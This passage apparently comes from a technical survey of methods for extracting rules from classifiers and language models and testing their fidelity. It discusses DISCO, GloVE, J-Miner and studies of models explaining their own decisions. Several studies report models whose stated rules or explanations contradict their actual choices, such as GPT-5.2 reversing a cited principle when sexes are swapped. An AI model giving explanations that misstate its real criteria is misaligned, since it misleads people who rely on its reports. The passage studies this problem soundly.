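A template can reveal only what its blanks allow. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, instead searched real texts for phrases that push a classifier towards a label regardless of the rest of the text. Their method, DISCO, first collects word sequences that occur often in the model's training data, for instance at least 20 times in a set of film reviews. It then keeps those that often occur together with one of the model's labels, using a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

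NPMI(s, y) = ln(P(y | s) / P(y)) / −ln P(s, y)

Here s is the phrase and y is the label. The measure is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The same formula works for other features. In the 400 comments, its value with the toxic label is 0.65 for an insult and 0.17 for a group name.

A phrase may correlate with a label only because of the words that usually surround it. DISCO therefore inserts the phrase into other texts to which the model gives both labels nearly equal probability. If the model's average probability for the label then exceeds 0.7, DISCO treats the phrase as a cause and keeps the rule. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on reviews in which every book review is positive and every film review is negative. If the model labels "this book is on the table" as positive, the phrase "this book" is enough on its own to produce that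 label.

Zhang and colleagues tested DISCO on BERT, on SBERT (a relative of BERT) and on an older type of network called an LSTM. The causal test removed 50 of the 67 candidate rules on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, but only 3 of 130 and 2 of 79 on two other datasets. The test texts are often ungrammatical because DISCO inserts a phrase wherever it needs to. One example is "generic slasher - movie nonsense , this film s not without style". A phrase that sways the model in such a text may not do so in a normal one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their neutral contexts may differ from the model's training texts.

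To test whether DISCO finds known shortcuts, the researchers planted some by adding phrases such as "ten nine eight seven" to training texts, mostly ones with the same label, and training new models. When the phrases were frequent and strongly tied to a label, DISCO found them on three of the four datasets, but not on SST-2.

Four machine-learning developers then judged whether each rule from the ordinary models was a "wrong reason", meaning that it made no sense or was implausible for the task. On a reading-comprehension dataset, where some rules consisted largely of punctuation, all four agreed on every rule. For BERT and SBERT on a dataset about climate change, their agreement was moderate or better (a kappa of at least 0.54). For the LSTM on SST-2, it was no better than chance (−0.04), mainly because of very short rules such as "n't" for a negative label. Negation does often signal criticism,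 so developers may disagree about whether the model is wrong to use it.

### Rules from a newer language model

These studies use models far smaller than current ones, and their results mainly show how the methods work. Methods for newer models include RuleSHAP and J-Miner, which later sections describe, and RuleChef, which lets a language model write the rules. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) has the language model propose search patterns for text, tests them on examples the model hasn't seen, and shows it groups of errors so that it can suggest corrections. The program keeps a correction only if the rules' overall score on the unseen examples doesn't fall or their precision rises. The rules form a kind of rule list, since the higher-priority rule applies when two conflict.

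Checking the patterns on unseen examples matters because a language model can easily write patterns that fit only the errors it was shown. On a separate task, finding personal details in court decisions, adding this check raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 63.2 to 83.5 for details with a regular format, such as dates. For names and other details that depend on meaning, it rose from 38.2 to 44.4.

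RuleChef can also learn from another model's answers, without human labels. Kovács and colleagues tried this with Kimi-K2-Instruct, which sorted bank customers' questions by purpose. After 10 answers, RuleChef had 14 rules, which covered 20.5% of 200 test questions. After 50 answers, it had 40 rules, which covered 49.5% and matched the dataset's own labels 96% of the time. Kimi scored 98% against the same labels, so the 96% measures the rules' accuracy rather than their fidelity to Kimi. Accuracy suits RuleChef's purpose, which is to replace an expensive model with cheap rules wherever possible. As an explanation of Kimi, the rules are incomplete because they leave out half of the questions, probably including many whose purpose depends on more than a few keywords.

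## Rules in words, summarised from decisions or stated by the model

A rule in plain language can refer to what a text means, for example "harmful if the writer asks how to make a weapon", whereas search patterns like RuleChef's can match only the wording. Researchers can get such rules by having another language model summarise many of the source model's decisions, or by asking the source model what rule it follows. With either method, a language model can easily write a reason that sounds convincing but had no influence on the label.

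### How CLoVE explains one decision

In October 2025, Gajcin and colleagues at IBM published a method for summarising a model's decisions as rules. Its first part, CLoVE, explains individual decisions, and its second part, GloVE, combines those explanations into rules. They extracted rules from two models that screen for harmful content, Granite Guardian 3.2 and the eight-billion-parameter LlamaGuard.

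Screening models often return only a label, so CLoVE uses a separate language model, the generator, to produce possible reasons. The generator writes an argument for each label, including the one the source model did not choose, and then reduces each argument to a few concepts.

Some of these concepts may have nothing to do with the decision. CLoVE therefore compares them with the words that influenced the source model, which it finds with LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME deletes random words from the text many times over, gives each shortened version to the model and records how probable the model finds the label. It then fits a weighted sum to these probabilities:

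p ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Here zᵢ is 1 if a version still contains word i and 0 if LIME deleted it. Versions closer to the original text count for more in the fit. The weight wᵢ estimates how much word i raises the probability of the label. For example, if the label's probability averages 85% across versions that keep a word and 50% across those without it, the word's weight is about 0.35. The calculation resembles Hoffman's regressions but uses many variants of one text instead of many different cases.

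Gajcin and colleagues illustrate CLoVE with the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which the source model wrongly labels harmful. LIME shows that "cut off" pushes the model towards "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" push it towards "harmless". A language model called the verifier then checks whether the important words for each label support the concepts for that label, and CLoVE drops the concepts that fail this check. The remaining concepts form the explanation: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

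The DESPITE part lists what favoured the other label. In this example, it suggests adding an exception for cooking to the definition of harm.

### How GloVE combines the explanations

GloVE puts all the explanations into one graph. Each concept is a point, and an arrow runs from every BECAUSE concept to every DESPITE concept in the same explanation. The fish question adds four points and four arrows, including one from "cutting off heads" to "culinary context".

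Such a graph soon becomes too large to read, so GloVE merges similar concepts over several rounds. In each round it picks a cluster of concepts that support the same label and have similar meanings, and a language model proposes several names for the cluster. A program called FactReasoner then estimates the probability that each concept entails a proposed name. "Stabbing" entails "violence", for instance, but not the reverse. GloVE chooses the name that the most concepts entail with a probability above a set threshold. It merges only those concepts into a new point and attaches their arrows to it.

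The entailment check rejects names that are too narrow but favours broad ones, because more concepts entail them. Nearly every concept on the harmful side entails "harmful content", but a rule with that name would only restate the label. Wang, Xu and Yang tried to prevent this label leakage in their features.

Merging can also produce combinations that no decision contained. For example, one explanation might have "stabbing" despite a video game context, and another "cutting off heads" despite a culinary context. If GloVE merges the two acts into "violence", the new rule also covers stabbing in a culinary context. Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves every arrow in the original graph, but their proof doesn't rule out extra combinations. They also prove a lower limit on the probability of a merged concept, given the concepts it came from. This limit is multiplied by the threshold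 in every round, so with a threshold of 0.9 it would fall to 59% of its starting value after five rounds.

In the finished graph, each concept with outgoing arrows gives a rule such as "harmful IF violence DESPITE video game context or culinary context", and a concept without any arrows gives a plain IF rule. A DESPITE rule applies to a text that contains the IF concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts. Taken literally, the example rule doesn't apply to a violent request with no innocent context, which the source model would presumably be even more likely to flag. Two rules can also conflict. If the model judged some other question about cooking harmless, the graph may also contain "harmless IF culinary context DESPITE violence", and both rules would apply to the fish question. A DESPITE rule records that one consideration outweighed another in some decision, but it doesn't explain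 why.

### How closely the rules match two source models

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE on seven public datasets for detecting harmful content. GELPE is an older method that collects the important words from many texts and fits a decision tree to them. The table gives the fidelity of the rules.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
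|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE was ahead on six datasets and tied on the remaining one. For LlamaGuard, GELPE was ahead on five datasets and GloVE only on SafeRLHF. GELPE's lead is partly misleading. On XSTest, its rules matched 63% of LlamaGuard's labels, but their F1 score was 0.08, against 0.66 for GloVE. A rule that labels almost every text "harmless" would produce figures like GELPE's, because it would match LlamaGuard's "harmless" labels but miss nearly all the texts LlamaGuard flags.

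The highest scores in the table are the least informative because they are on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which are collections of harmful requests. A rule that labelled everything harmful would do well on them. On the four datasets that clearly mix harmful and harmless texts (BeaverTails, OpenAIMod, SafeRLHF and XSTest), GloVE's average fidelity was 78% for Granite Guardian and 65% for LlamaGuard.

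Small differences in these figures mean little, because the full method's fidelity differed by up to nine percentage points when Gajcin and colleagues measured it again in a second experiment. That experiment compared the full method with a version that lacked the FactReasoner check. Without the check, fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm but rose from 93% to 100% on HarmBench.

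The rules were also more robust than the models they describe. When the researchers pasted unrelated material around the OpenAIMod texts, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by four. This would be an advantage in a replacement classifier, but it is a fault in an explanation, because the rules failed to reproduce the model's drop in accuracy. The model and the rules had been about equally accurate on the full dataset. If that was also true of this sample, they must have labelled about a third of the altered texts differently.

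Gajcin et al. tested whether the rules help people by showing 18 IBM colleagues either GloVE's or GELPE's explanation and asking them to guess how the model would label ten XSTest prompts. Participants were right 60% of the time with GloVE's explanation and 58% with GELPE's, a difference that was not significant, though they rated GloVE's as more useful. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether either one helped, and 60% is not far above guessing. Gajcin et al. conclude that participants struggled to understand the rules.

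### Whether the concepts caused the decisions

Gajcin and colleagues describe CLoVE's concepts as "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but the method doesn't test this. LIME changes the text and queries the model again, so its weights are evidence about the effect of words. The verifier only checks whether a concept fits those words, and many concepts can fit the same words. With "cut off", for example, the model may have responded to violence, to injured animals or just to a phrase that often appears in descriptions of violence, and the verifier could accept all three.

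The verifier can also accept reasons that have little support. In the fish example, it accepted "genuine inquiry" as a reason for "harmless", although the important words for that label were "fish" and "cooking". These words suggest that the topic is cooking, but they hardly show that the person is asking sincerely.

LIME estimates word weights by removing words from the question, but the question without "cut off" is no longer a normal sentence, and the model may treat broken sentences differently. Like the scorecard's points, the weights also can't show that two words matter only together. If "cut off" affects the model's classification only when "heads" follows, LIME will spread the effect over both.

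A direct test would change the concept and keep as much else as possible the same. "How do I take the heads off some fish I am cooking?" describes the same act without the phrase "cut off". If the model labels this harmless, the model was probably reacting to the phrase. "How do I cut off the crusts of some bread I am baking?" keeps the phrase but doesn't mention heads. If the model still labels this harmful, cutting off heads can't be the whole reason. Without such tests, a GloVE rule only predicts the labels in words people can understand, and Hoffman's caution about his formulas applies to it too.

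### Asking for a rule the researcher already knows

A researcher who asks the source model for its own rule usually has no correct answer to compare the reply with. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, avoided this problem by using rules they had chosen. Their test set, ArticulateRules, contains strings of five words or digits, each labelled true or false by a simple rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". They finished most of the work by June 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

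Sherburn and colleagues first give a model labelled strings in its prompt and ask it to label a new one. They then test it on altered strings that distinguish the intended rule from similar ones. If the rule requires the word "cat", for instance, an altered string may contain the Spanish "gato" instead. A model that also labels these correctly is behaving almost exactly as the known rule predicts. Finally, they ask the model for the rule, either as a choice between two options or in its own words. GPT-4 grades the written answers, and a different rule also counts as correct if it describes the model's behaviour.

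The table gives each model's average accuracy on the three rules it classified best.

| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Choosing the rule | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| Babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| Ada | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |

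GPT-3 labelled nearly as well as GPT-4 but could almost never write down the rule. It did no better than chance even when choosing the rule from two options. A model can therefore classify well without being able to state its rule.

GPT-4 could have reached 72% by working out the rule from the labelled strings in its prompt, as a person could, rather than by observing its own processing. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show which of the two it did.

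The researchers also trained GPT-3 further on labelled strings (fine-tuning), which raised its accuracy above 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for ten rules. When asked to write these rules, it scored 0% on all ten. The researchers then trained it on correct explanations of nine of the rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored 0% on seven rules and exceeded 15% on only one.

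### When the stated rule comes before the labels

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, found a much closer match between GPT-4's stated rules and its labels. They used an experiment that psychologists had designed for people. The model is given small sets of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", and has to infer from labelled examples which of them are "wudsy", an invented word. After each set, it states a rule and labels the next set. Of the 112 hidden rules, 34 combined features with words like "and", "or" and "not", as in "circle or blue". The other 78 were quantified rules, which compare an object with the rest of its set, as in "the only blue object".

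GPT-4's labels followed its stated rule for 96.3% of objects under the simpler rules and for 95.5% in a sample of the quantified ones. But the stated rule often differed from the hidden rule. By the last set, the stated rule fit all the labels so far in 15 of the 34 simpler cases and in none of the 78 quantified ones.

The stated rules were also longer than they needed to be. For "circle or blue", GPT-4 gave the equivalent "blue or (yellow or green circle)". For "the only blue object", it gave "small blue (rectangle or triangle)", which accounted for 82% of the labels. It seems to have combined features of earlier positive examples. None of its final rules referred to the other objects in a set.

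Loo and colleagues think the close match most likely means that the stated rule and the labels come from the same internal representation. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 applied the rule it had just written, since it wrote the rule before the labels in the same reply. The 96.3% would then show that GPT-4 can follow a written rule, but not that it can state the rule it would have used anyway.

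Another of their results supports this reading. Under the simpler rules, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the last quarter of objects correctly when it only had to label them, and 93.4% when it had to state a rule first. Under the quantified rules, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.7%. Since the prompt is part of the source model f, asking for a rule creates a slightly different classifier, and a stated rule that fits this classifier may not fit the original.

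A researcher can avoid this by collecting the labels first and asking for the rule in a separate conversation. Another labeller, human or machine, should then apply the rule, because the source model could label cases as it did before wherever the wording is vague.

### Writing an algorithm of its own decisions

Das, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs faithfully generate their layperson-understandable 'self'?*, describe a three-step procedure called ReQuesting. The model first does a task, such as naming the laws that apply to a set of facts. It then writes the steps it took as an algorithm that a layperson could follow, and finally repeats the task by following the algorithm. Das and colleagues report that the second run reproduced the first to a high degree in law, health and finance.

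How reproducible the answers are depends on the measure. According to the blogger dybilar (2024), in notes on the paper, Gemini's overall score on the law-naming task was 98% reproducible, but the overlap between the answers in the two runs was only 0.52. The blogger discloses a friendly professional relationship with one of the co-authors. Overlap is the number of items in both answers divided by the number in either. If the first run names three laws and the second names two of these and one new one, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Two runs can be equally accurate but give many different answers, just as a rule can match a model's accuracy with low fidelity. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between repeated runs.

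The overlap was much higher on another task, predicting human rights violations. It was 0.96 when Gemini followed its own algorithm and 0.94 when Llama 3 followed Gemini's. Since another model can use the algorithm almost as well, it may just describe a sensible way to do the task, with little that is specific to Gemini.

### Tests on newer models

Studies from 2026 report mixed results for newer models. The study closest to a test of a stated classification rule uses images. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, how much of an object must be a certain colour for the object to count as that colour. They then showed the models line drawings with 0% to 100% of the object filled in. An answer followed the rule if the model named the colour when coverage reached its stated threshold, and answered "white"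 otherwise.

For objects with a typical colour, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one reply, it set a threshold of 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and still answered "red". All five models followed their rules less often for objects in their typical colour than for plain shapes. After allowing for the density of the drawings, the gap ranged from 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32 for Qwen3.5-9B. The models' implicit rule evidently included what an object usually looks like, which a threshold leaves out.

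Some of these failures may be perceptual errors. When asked for the coverage directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini estimated it closely, but the other three models tended to overestimate it. A model that estimates 40% coverage as 55% could name the colour while applying a 50% threshold.

People misstated their thresholds too. Nemitz and colleagues gave a similar task to 173 people, whose stated threshold averaged 60% if they were asked beforehand and 52% if asked afterwards. In practice, the two groups switched to the colour at about 33% and 26% respectively. The researchers argue that people follow their rule but overestimate how much colour they see. Yet the earlier work they cite found overestimates of only 10% to 20%, which seems too small to explain the whole gap. An object's typical colour had no detectable effect on how well people followed their rules, and this is the clearer difference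 between people and models.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result, though for explanations of single decisions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The model answered and explained its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then had to guess the first model's answer for a similar person who differed in at most two features. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

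gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is its accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models. This is evidence that the models have some access to their own criteria, because if self-explanations were only plausible guesses, a stronger model's explanations should help at least as much.

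Even the best explanations left almost two-thirds of the predictors' errors uncorrected, and about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men, contrary to that principle.

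A model could also explain a decision by naming a change to the text that would have altered it, which the researcher can check by having the model label the changed text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne's summary of a 2025 paper written with colleagues, reports that models can't reliably do this well. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl (2025) likewise found that the proposed changes don't always alter the label, and so generated several proposals and kept one that did alter it when tested.

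### Rules from the prompt and dispositions from training

A model's ability to state its rule probably depends in part on where it learned the rule. In Loo and colleagues' task, GPT-4 learned the rule from examples in the prompt, and it could still use those examples to work out the rule when it had to state it. A model's criteria for toxicity, by contrast, come mainly from training and are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it has no examples to reread. Training a model to give certain labels doesn't require it to learn a description of what it is doing. When asked for one, it may fall back on the usual explanation for such a task. Randl's results point this way, since models that picked out the important words in a text seemed to be guessing from their training data.

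ArticulateRules fits this account only loosely. The fine-tuned GPT-3 failed to write the rules despite having 32 labelled examples in its prompt, so a weak model can fail even when it is given the evidence.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tracks how the ability to report learned preferences develops during training. The researchers trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to make choices that reflected set preferences for 100 characters, then tested whether the models could report those preferences. The models were trained only on choices, not on reports. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 on its choices but only about 0.25 on its reports. Later, it scored 0.92 and 0.83, so it learned to report the preferences after it had learned to act on them. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also made good choices, but their reports ended up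 with negative scores, which means that they tended to contradict the preferences.

A model can sometimes report a disposition it acquired in training, but we can't tell from its decisions whether it can. A stated rule should therefore count as another candidate for the extracted rule g. Suppose the model in the invented example states the rule "toxic if the comment insults someone". This plausible rule is essentially the decision tree's rule, and it also leaves out the effect of group names.

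## Testing whether the extracted rule matches the model

In the invented example, the rule "toxic if the comment contains an insult" has a fidelity of 86.5%, even though it leaves out the effect of group names. A rule therefore has to pass tests besides fidelity, whether it comes from a fitting program or from the model's output.

### What average fidelity rewards

Suppose the researcher adds the missing clause, so that the rule becomes "toxic if the comment contains an insult or names a group". In the third row, the new clause matches the model's label on the 40 comments that the model flags but not on the 60 that it doesn't. Fidelity falls to 81.5%. A program that searches for the rule with the highest fidelity will therefore discard the clause that describes the model's bias.

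| | Insult rule | Insult-or-group rule |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the model, all 400 comments | 346 (86.5%) | 326 (81.5%) |
| Matches people, all 400 comments | 365 (91.3%) | 285 (71.3%) |
| Matches the model, 41 disagreement cases | 11 | 41 |
| Matches the model, other 359 comments | 335 | 285 |

The insult rule matches people better than it matches the model. The model and people label 41 comments differently (the disagreement cases), and 30 of these name a group without insulting anyone. The insult rule gives all 30 the human label, so it matches the model on only 11 of the 41. The insult-or-group rule matches the model on all 41, but it also flags 60 comments that neither the model nor people flag. Fidelity on disagreement cases should therefore be reported alongside average fidelity, because a rule that does well on only one of them is still a poor description of the model.

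Much of the 86.5% agreement between the model and the insult rule would also be expected by chance. The model matches the human labels on 89.75% of the comments and the insult rule matches them on 91.25%. If their disagreements with the human labels were independent, they would still agree with each other on about 82.8% of the comments. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image-recognition networks with people, corrects for this by applying Cohen's kappa to whether each classifier was right or wrong on each input, a measure called error consistency. For the insult rule it gives (0.865 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or about 0.22. The insult-or-group rule scores 0.44 despite its lower fidelity, because it more often disagrees with the human labels on the same comments as the model does. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) makes the same point about vision models, that uncorrected overlap mostly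 reflects how accurate the two classifiers are.

The correction is imperfect because the possible range of the score still depends on how accurate each classifier is, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out. Scores for two rules with very different accuracy are therefore only roughly comparable. A rule that matched every human label would score exactly zero, whatever labels the model gave.

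Fidelity can also be high just because nearly all the inputs have the same label, as with GloVE's 98% on a collection of harmful requests. The few percent that a rule misses may be what makes the model different from a simpler one. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numbers rather than classes and found that simple imitations could match a network closely and still lose its advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the imitations predicted the real data worse than a linear formula fitted directly to it.

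### Rates instead of yes or no

The insult-or-group rule fails because it must label either all or none of the comments in the third row toxic. A rule that gives rates, like the shares at the ends of the decision tree's branches, doesn't have this problem. It shows the 40% for comments with only a group name, although its majority labels and fidelity are the same as the insult rule's.

For a search to keep the clause, its score must take the rates into account. One such score is the average penalty of −log₂ p per comment, where p is the probability the rule gave to the label the model chose. The average penalty is 0.534 when the rates are based on insults alone (94% with an insult and 21% without) and 0.431 when they are based on both features. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the rule gives the true rates. The researcher should calculate it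 on new comments, since extra features nearly always lower the penalty on the comments used to fit the rule.

### Fidelity within each group

Another check is to calculate fidelity separately for each kind of input. The insult rule matches the model on 94% of comments that don't name a group and 79% of those that do.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how fidelity differed between groups for four explanation methods, using tabular data on income, law students, hospital patients and criminal defendants. LIME's overall fidelity was above 85%, but for one racial group in the law-student data it was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For methods that imitate the whole model with one simple model, as an extracted rule does, the largest shortfall was 13.5 points. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the smallest,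 and giving each group equal weight when fitting decision trees didn't help on most datasets.

They also proved how these errors distort a judgement about bias. Count a toxic label as 1 and any other label as 0, and let the error on a comment be the rule's label minus the model's. Then:

(gap in the rule) − (gap in the model) = (mean error, group named) − (mean error, no group named)

The model flags 69% of the comments that name a group and 46% of the others, a gap of 23 points. The insult rule flags 50% of each, so its gap is zero. The rule's mean error, which is its flag rate minus the model's, is −19 points for comments that name a group and +4 points for the others. The 23-point difference between these errors is the gap the rule misses. Someone who looked for bias in the rule would find none, because the rule's errors remove all of it. Positive and negative errors cancel in these means,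 so a rule can show the right gap and still mislabel many comments of both kinds.

### J-Miner: rules from a model's internal states

Researchers rarely report fidelity on disagreement cases for language models. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, August 2026), which extracts rules from a model's internal states, is an exception. For each of six two-class tasks, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and used it as the source model.

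As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a state, for every word or word fragment. J-Miner translates these states into words with the Jacobian lens, a technique that Wes Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. The lens estimates how a state in a middle layer would affect the final layer, and so which words in the model's vocabulary the state makes more likely. J-Miner keeps the top three words at each position in roughly the last ten of the model's 24 layers and pools them for the whole text. Each word becomes a yes-or-no variable for whether it appears in that pool. Gao and colleagues exclude class names, such as "toxic", because these would leak the label.

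When a variable was active, its name appeared in the text only 9.8% of the time on average. For instance, the lens gives "amazing" at the word "soooo" in the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad".

J-Miner drops variables that are active in fewer than 3% of the texts and ranks the rest by how differently they behave in the two classes:

Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|

Here π₁(v) is the share of texts in which variable v is active among those the source model gives one label, and π₀(v) is the share among those it gives the other. The formula works for any yes-or-no feature. In the 400 comments, 82% of those the model flags contain an insult, compared with 7% of those it passes, so Δ is 0.75. For group names, Δ is only 0.24. Gao and colleagues prove that the top-ranked variable makes the best single-variable rule if both classes count equally. But a variable that matters only in combination with another,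 like sarcasm in the earlier example of praise, can rank near the bottom. In practice, using the ranking seems to reduce fidelity only slightly, at least for small rules. The two top-ranked variables gave an average fidelity of 81.1%, compared with 82.1% for the best pairs from an exhaustive search.

J-Miner builds two kinds of rule from the 16 top variables. A Boolean rule joins up to five of them with "and", "or" and "not", and a scorecard uses all 16. For comparison, Gao and colleagues fitted scorecards the same way to 16 words that literally occur in the texts. The table gives fidelity on texts not used to choose the variables or fit the rules.

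| Task | One variable | Boolean rule | Scorecard, 16 variables | Scorecard, 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
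| Mean | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

The test sets contain equal numbers of each class, and a rule that always gave the same label would average about 54%. The scorecards also reached a fidelity of 77.3% to 95.3% on four of the tasks with larger Qwen models and small models from three other families. The largest of these models has about four billion parameters, and each was fine-tuned for a single task. We don't know whether 16 variables would predict the labels as well for a large general model that receives its definition of toxicity in a prompt.

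J-Miner needs the model's internal states as well as its labels, so a researcher can use it on a model with published weights but not on a commercial one that returns only answers.

### Where the source model and the human label differ

The source models disagreed with the datasets' labels, known as gold labels, on 281 of the 3,300 test texts. These texts best show whether a rule follows the model or the gold labels, because it can't match both. Gao and colleagues also tested a control that kept J-Miner's 16 variables but fitted the points to the gold labels instead of the model's.

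| Scorecard | Mean fidelity, all test texts | Follows the model on the 281 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 variables, points fitted to the model's labels | 88.8% | 66.2% (186) |
| 16 variables, points fitted to gold labels | 88.7% | 63.7% (179) |
| 16 literal words, points fitted to the model's labels | 71.7% | 50.9% (143) |

J-Miner's rules match the model's classifications on about 90% of the texts where the model agrees with the gold label, but on only two-thirds of the texts where it disagrees. The average therefore overstates how reliable the rules are for explaining why a model departs from human labels.

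The rules built on internal variables still beat the word-based ones by 43 texts, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00015). The internal variables evidently carry information about where the model departs from the human labels that a short list of words doesn't. If the model misclassifies a harmless comment as hateful, its internal states may already encode "hate", and any sensible rule built on that variable will repeat the mistake.

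The control makes it doubtful that the points themselves capture anything particular to the model. A scorecard with points fitted to the gold labels had practically the same overall fidelity as one with points fitted to the model's labels. The latter matched the model on seven more texts out of 281, and Gao and colleagues report no test of that difference. However, the control isn't fully independent of the model, because J-Miner had already used the model's labels to choose the variables.

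Some of the 281 disagreements may also be errors in the gold labels. If a dataset labels an obviously hostile comment harmless, the model and almost any reasonable rule will both label it toxic, and their agreement will count as evidence that the rule follows the model. A researcher could have people relabel the disagreements, then recalculate the figure using only the cases where they confirm the original label.

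In another experiment in the study, fidelity rose as the explanation got worse. Gao and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict the 16 variables from the text alone, and fed its predictions into the same scorecards. When they also trained this network to match the source model's verdicts, fidelity rose to 93.3%, compared with 88.8% when the scorecards used the true variables. Yet the network got about four of the 16 variables wrong in a typical text, slightly more than a version trained only on the variables. Its mistakes tended to push the score towards the source model's verdict, so the scorecards matched its verdicts more often, but partly for reasons that weren't present in the source model.

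### New and shifted inputs

A rule should at least be tested on texts that were not used to build it, but new texts from the same source have the same mix of features. A second ordinary sample of comments, like the first, would not reveal that the insult rule is missing a clause. A test set with a different mix of features can reveal the missing clause.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built this kind of shift into *ALMANACS*, a test of explanations. They argue that when inputs are familiar, one can predict a model's answers by comparing new cases with known ones, without understanding how the model decides. They generated yes-or-no questions about scenarios such as hiring or harmful requests from templates with five blanks, and used some of the phrases for the blanks only in the test questions. GPT-4 read ten similar questions and the model's answers, with or without explanations, then predicted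 the model's probability of answering yes to a new question.

They scored the predictions by their distance from the model's actual probabilities (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also a proper scoring rule). Without explanations, the average distance was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. Across four kinds of explanation, including the model's own reasons, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so none helped consistently. Both were small models from 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the explanations concerned single answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues obtained more favourable results with newer models, but on an easier task in which the predictor saw an explanation for a nearly identical case.

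A researcher can check an extracted rule the same way, by fitting it on comments about some groups and topics and testing it on others. If "names a group" is the feature that matters, the rule should still match the model's classifications for a group that didn't appear in the original comments. If its fidelity drops, the model may be responding to particular names instead.

### Editing the feature that the rule names

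A rule can pass all the tests so far because its feature tends to occur alongside the real cause of the model's label. To find out whether the feature itself affects the label, the researcher has to change it and see whether the label changes too, as with the reworded fish question.

In the invented example, the researcher could take the 100 comments that name a group without an insult and replace each group's name with a neutral phrase such as "my neighbours". If group names are the cause, the share the model flags should fall from 40% to about 2%. If it stays near 40%, the cause is something else in those comments. If group names are the cause, adding one to comments that have neither a group name nor an insult should also raise the share flagged from 2% to about 40%.

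The researcher should edit all 100 comments, not just the 40 flagged ones. If the model's labels are partly random, some of the 40 would lose their toxic label on a second run even without an edit, and this would look like an effect of the edit. The researcher should also make a comparable edit that the rule treats as irrelevant, such as replacing the name of a city, because any rewording may change a borderline label.

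Gao and colleagues ran a simple version of this test. For each text, they took the active variable with the most points in the scorecard, deleted the words at which the lens had detected it, and checked whether the source model's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. As a control, they deleted the same number of random words. In one comment, the lens had detected "hate" at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the model's label to non-toxic, while deleting two random words, "won" and "best", didn't.

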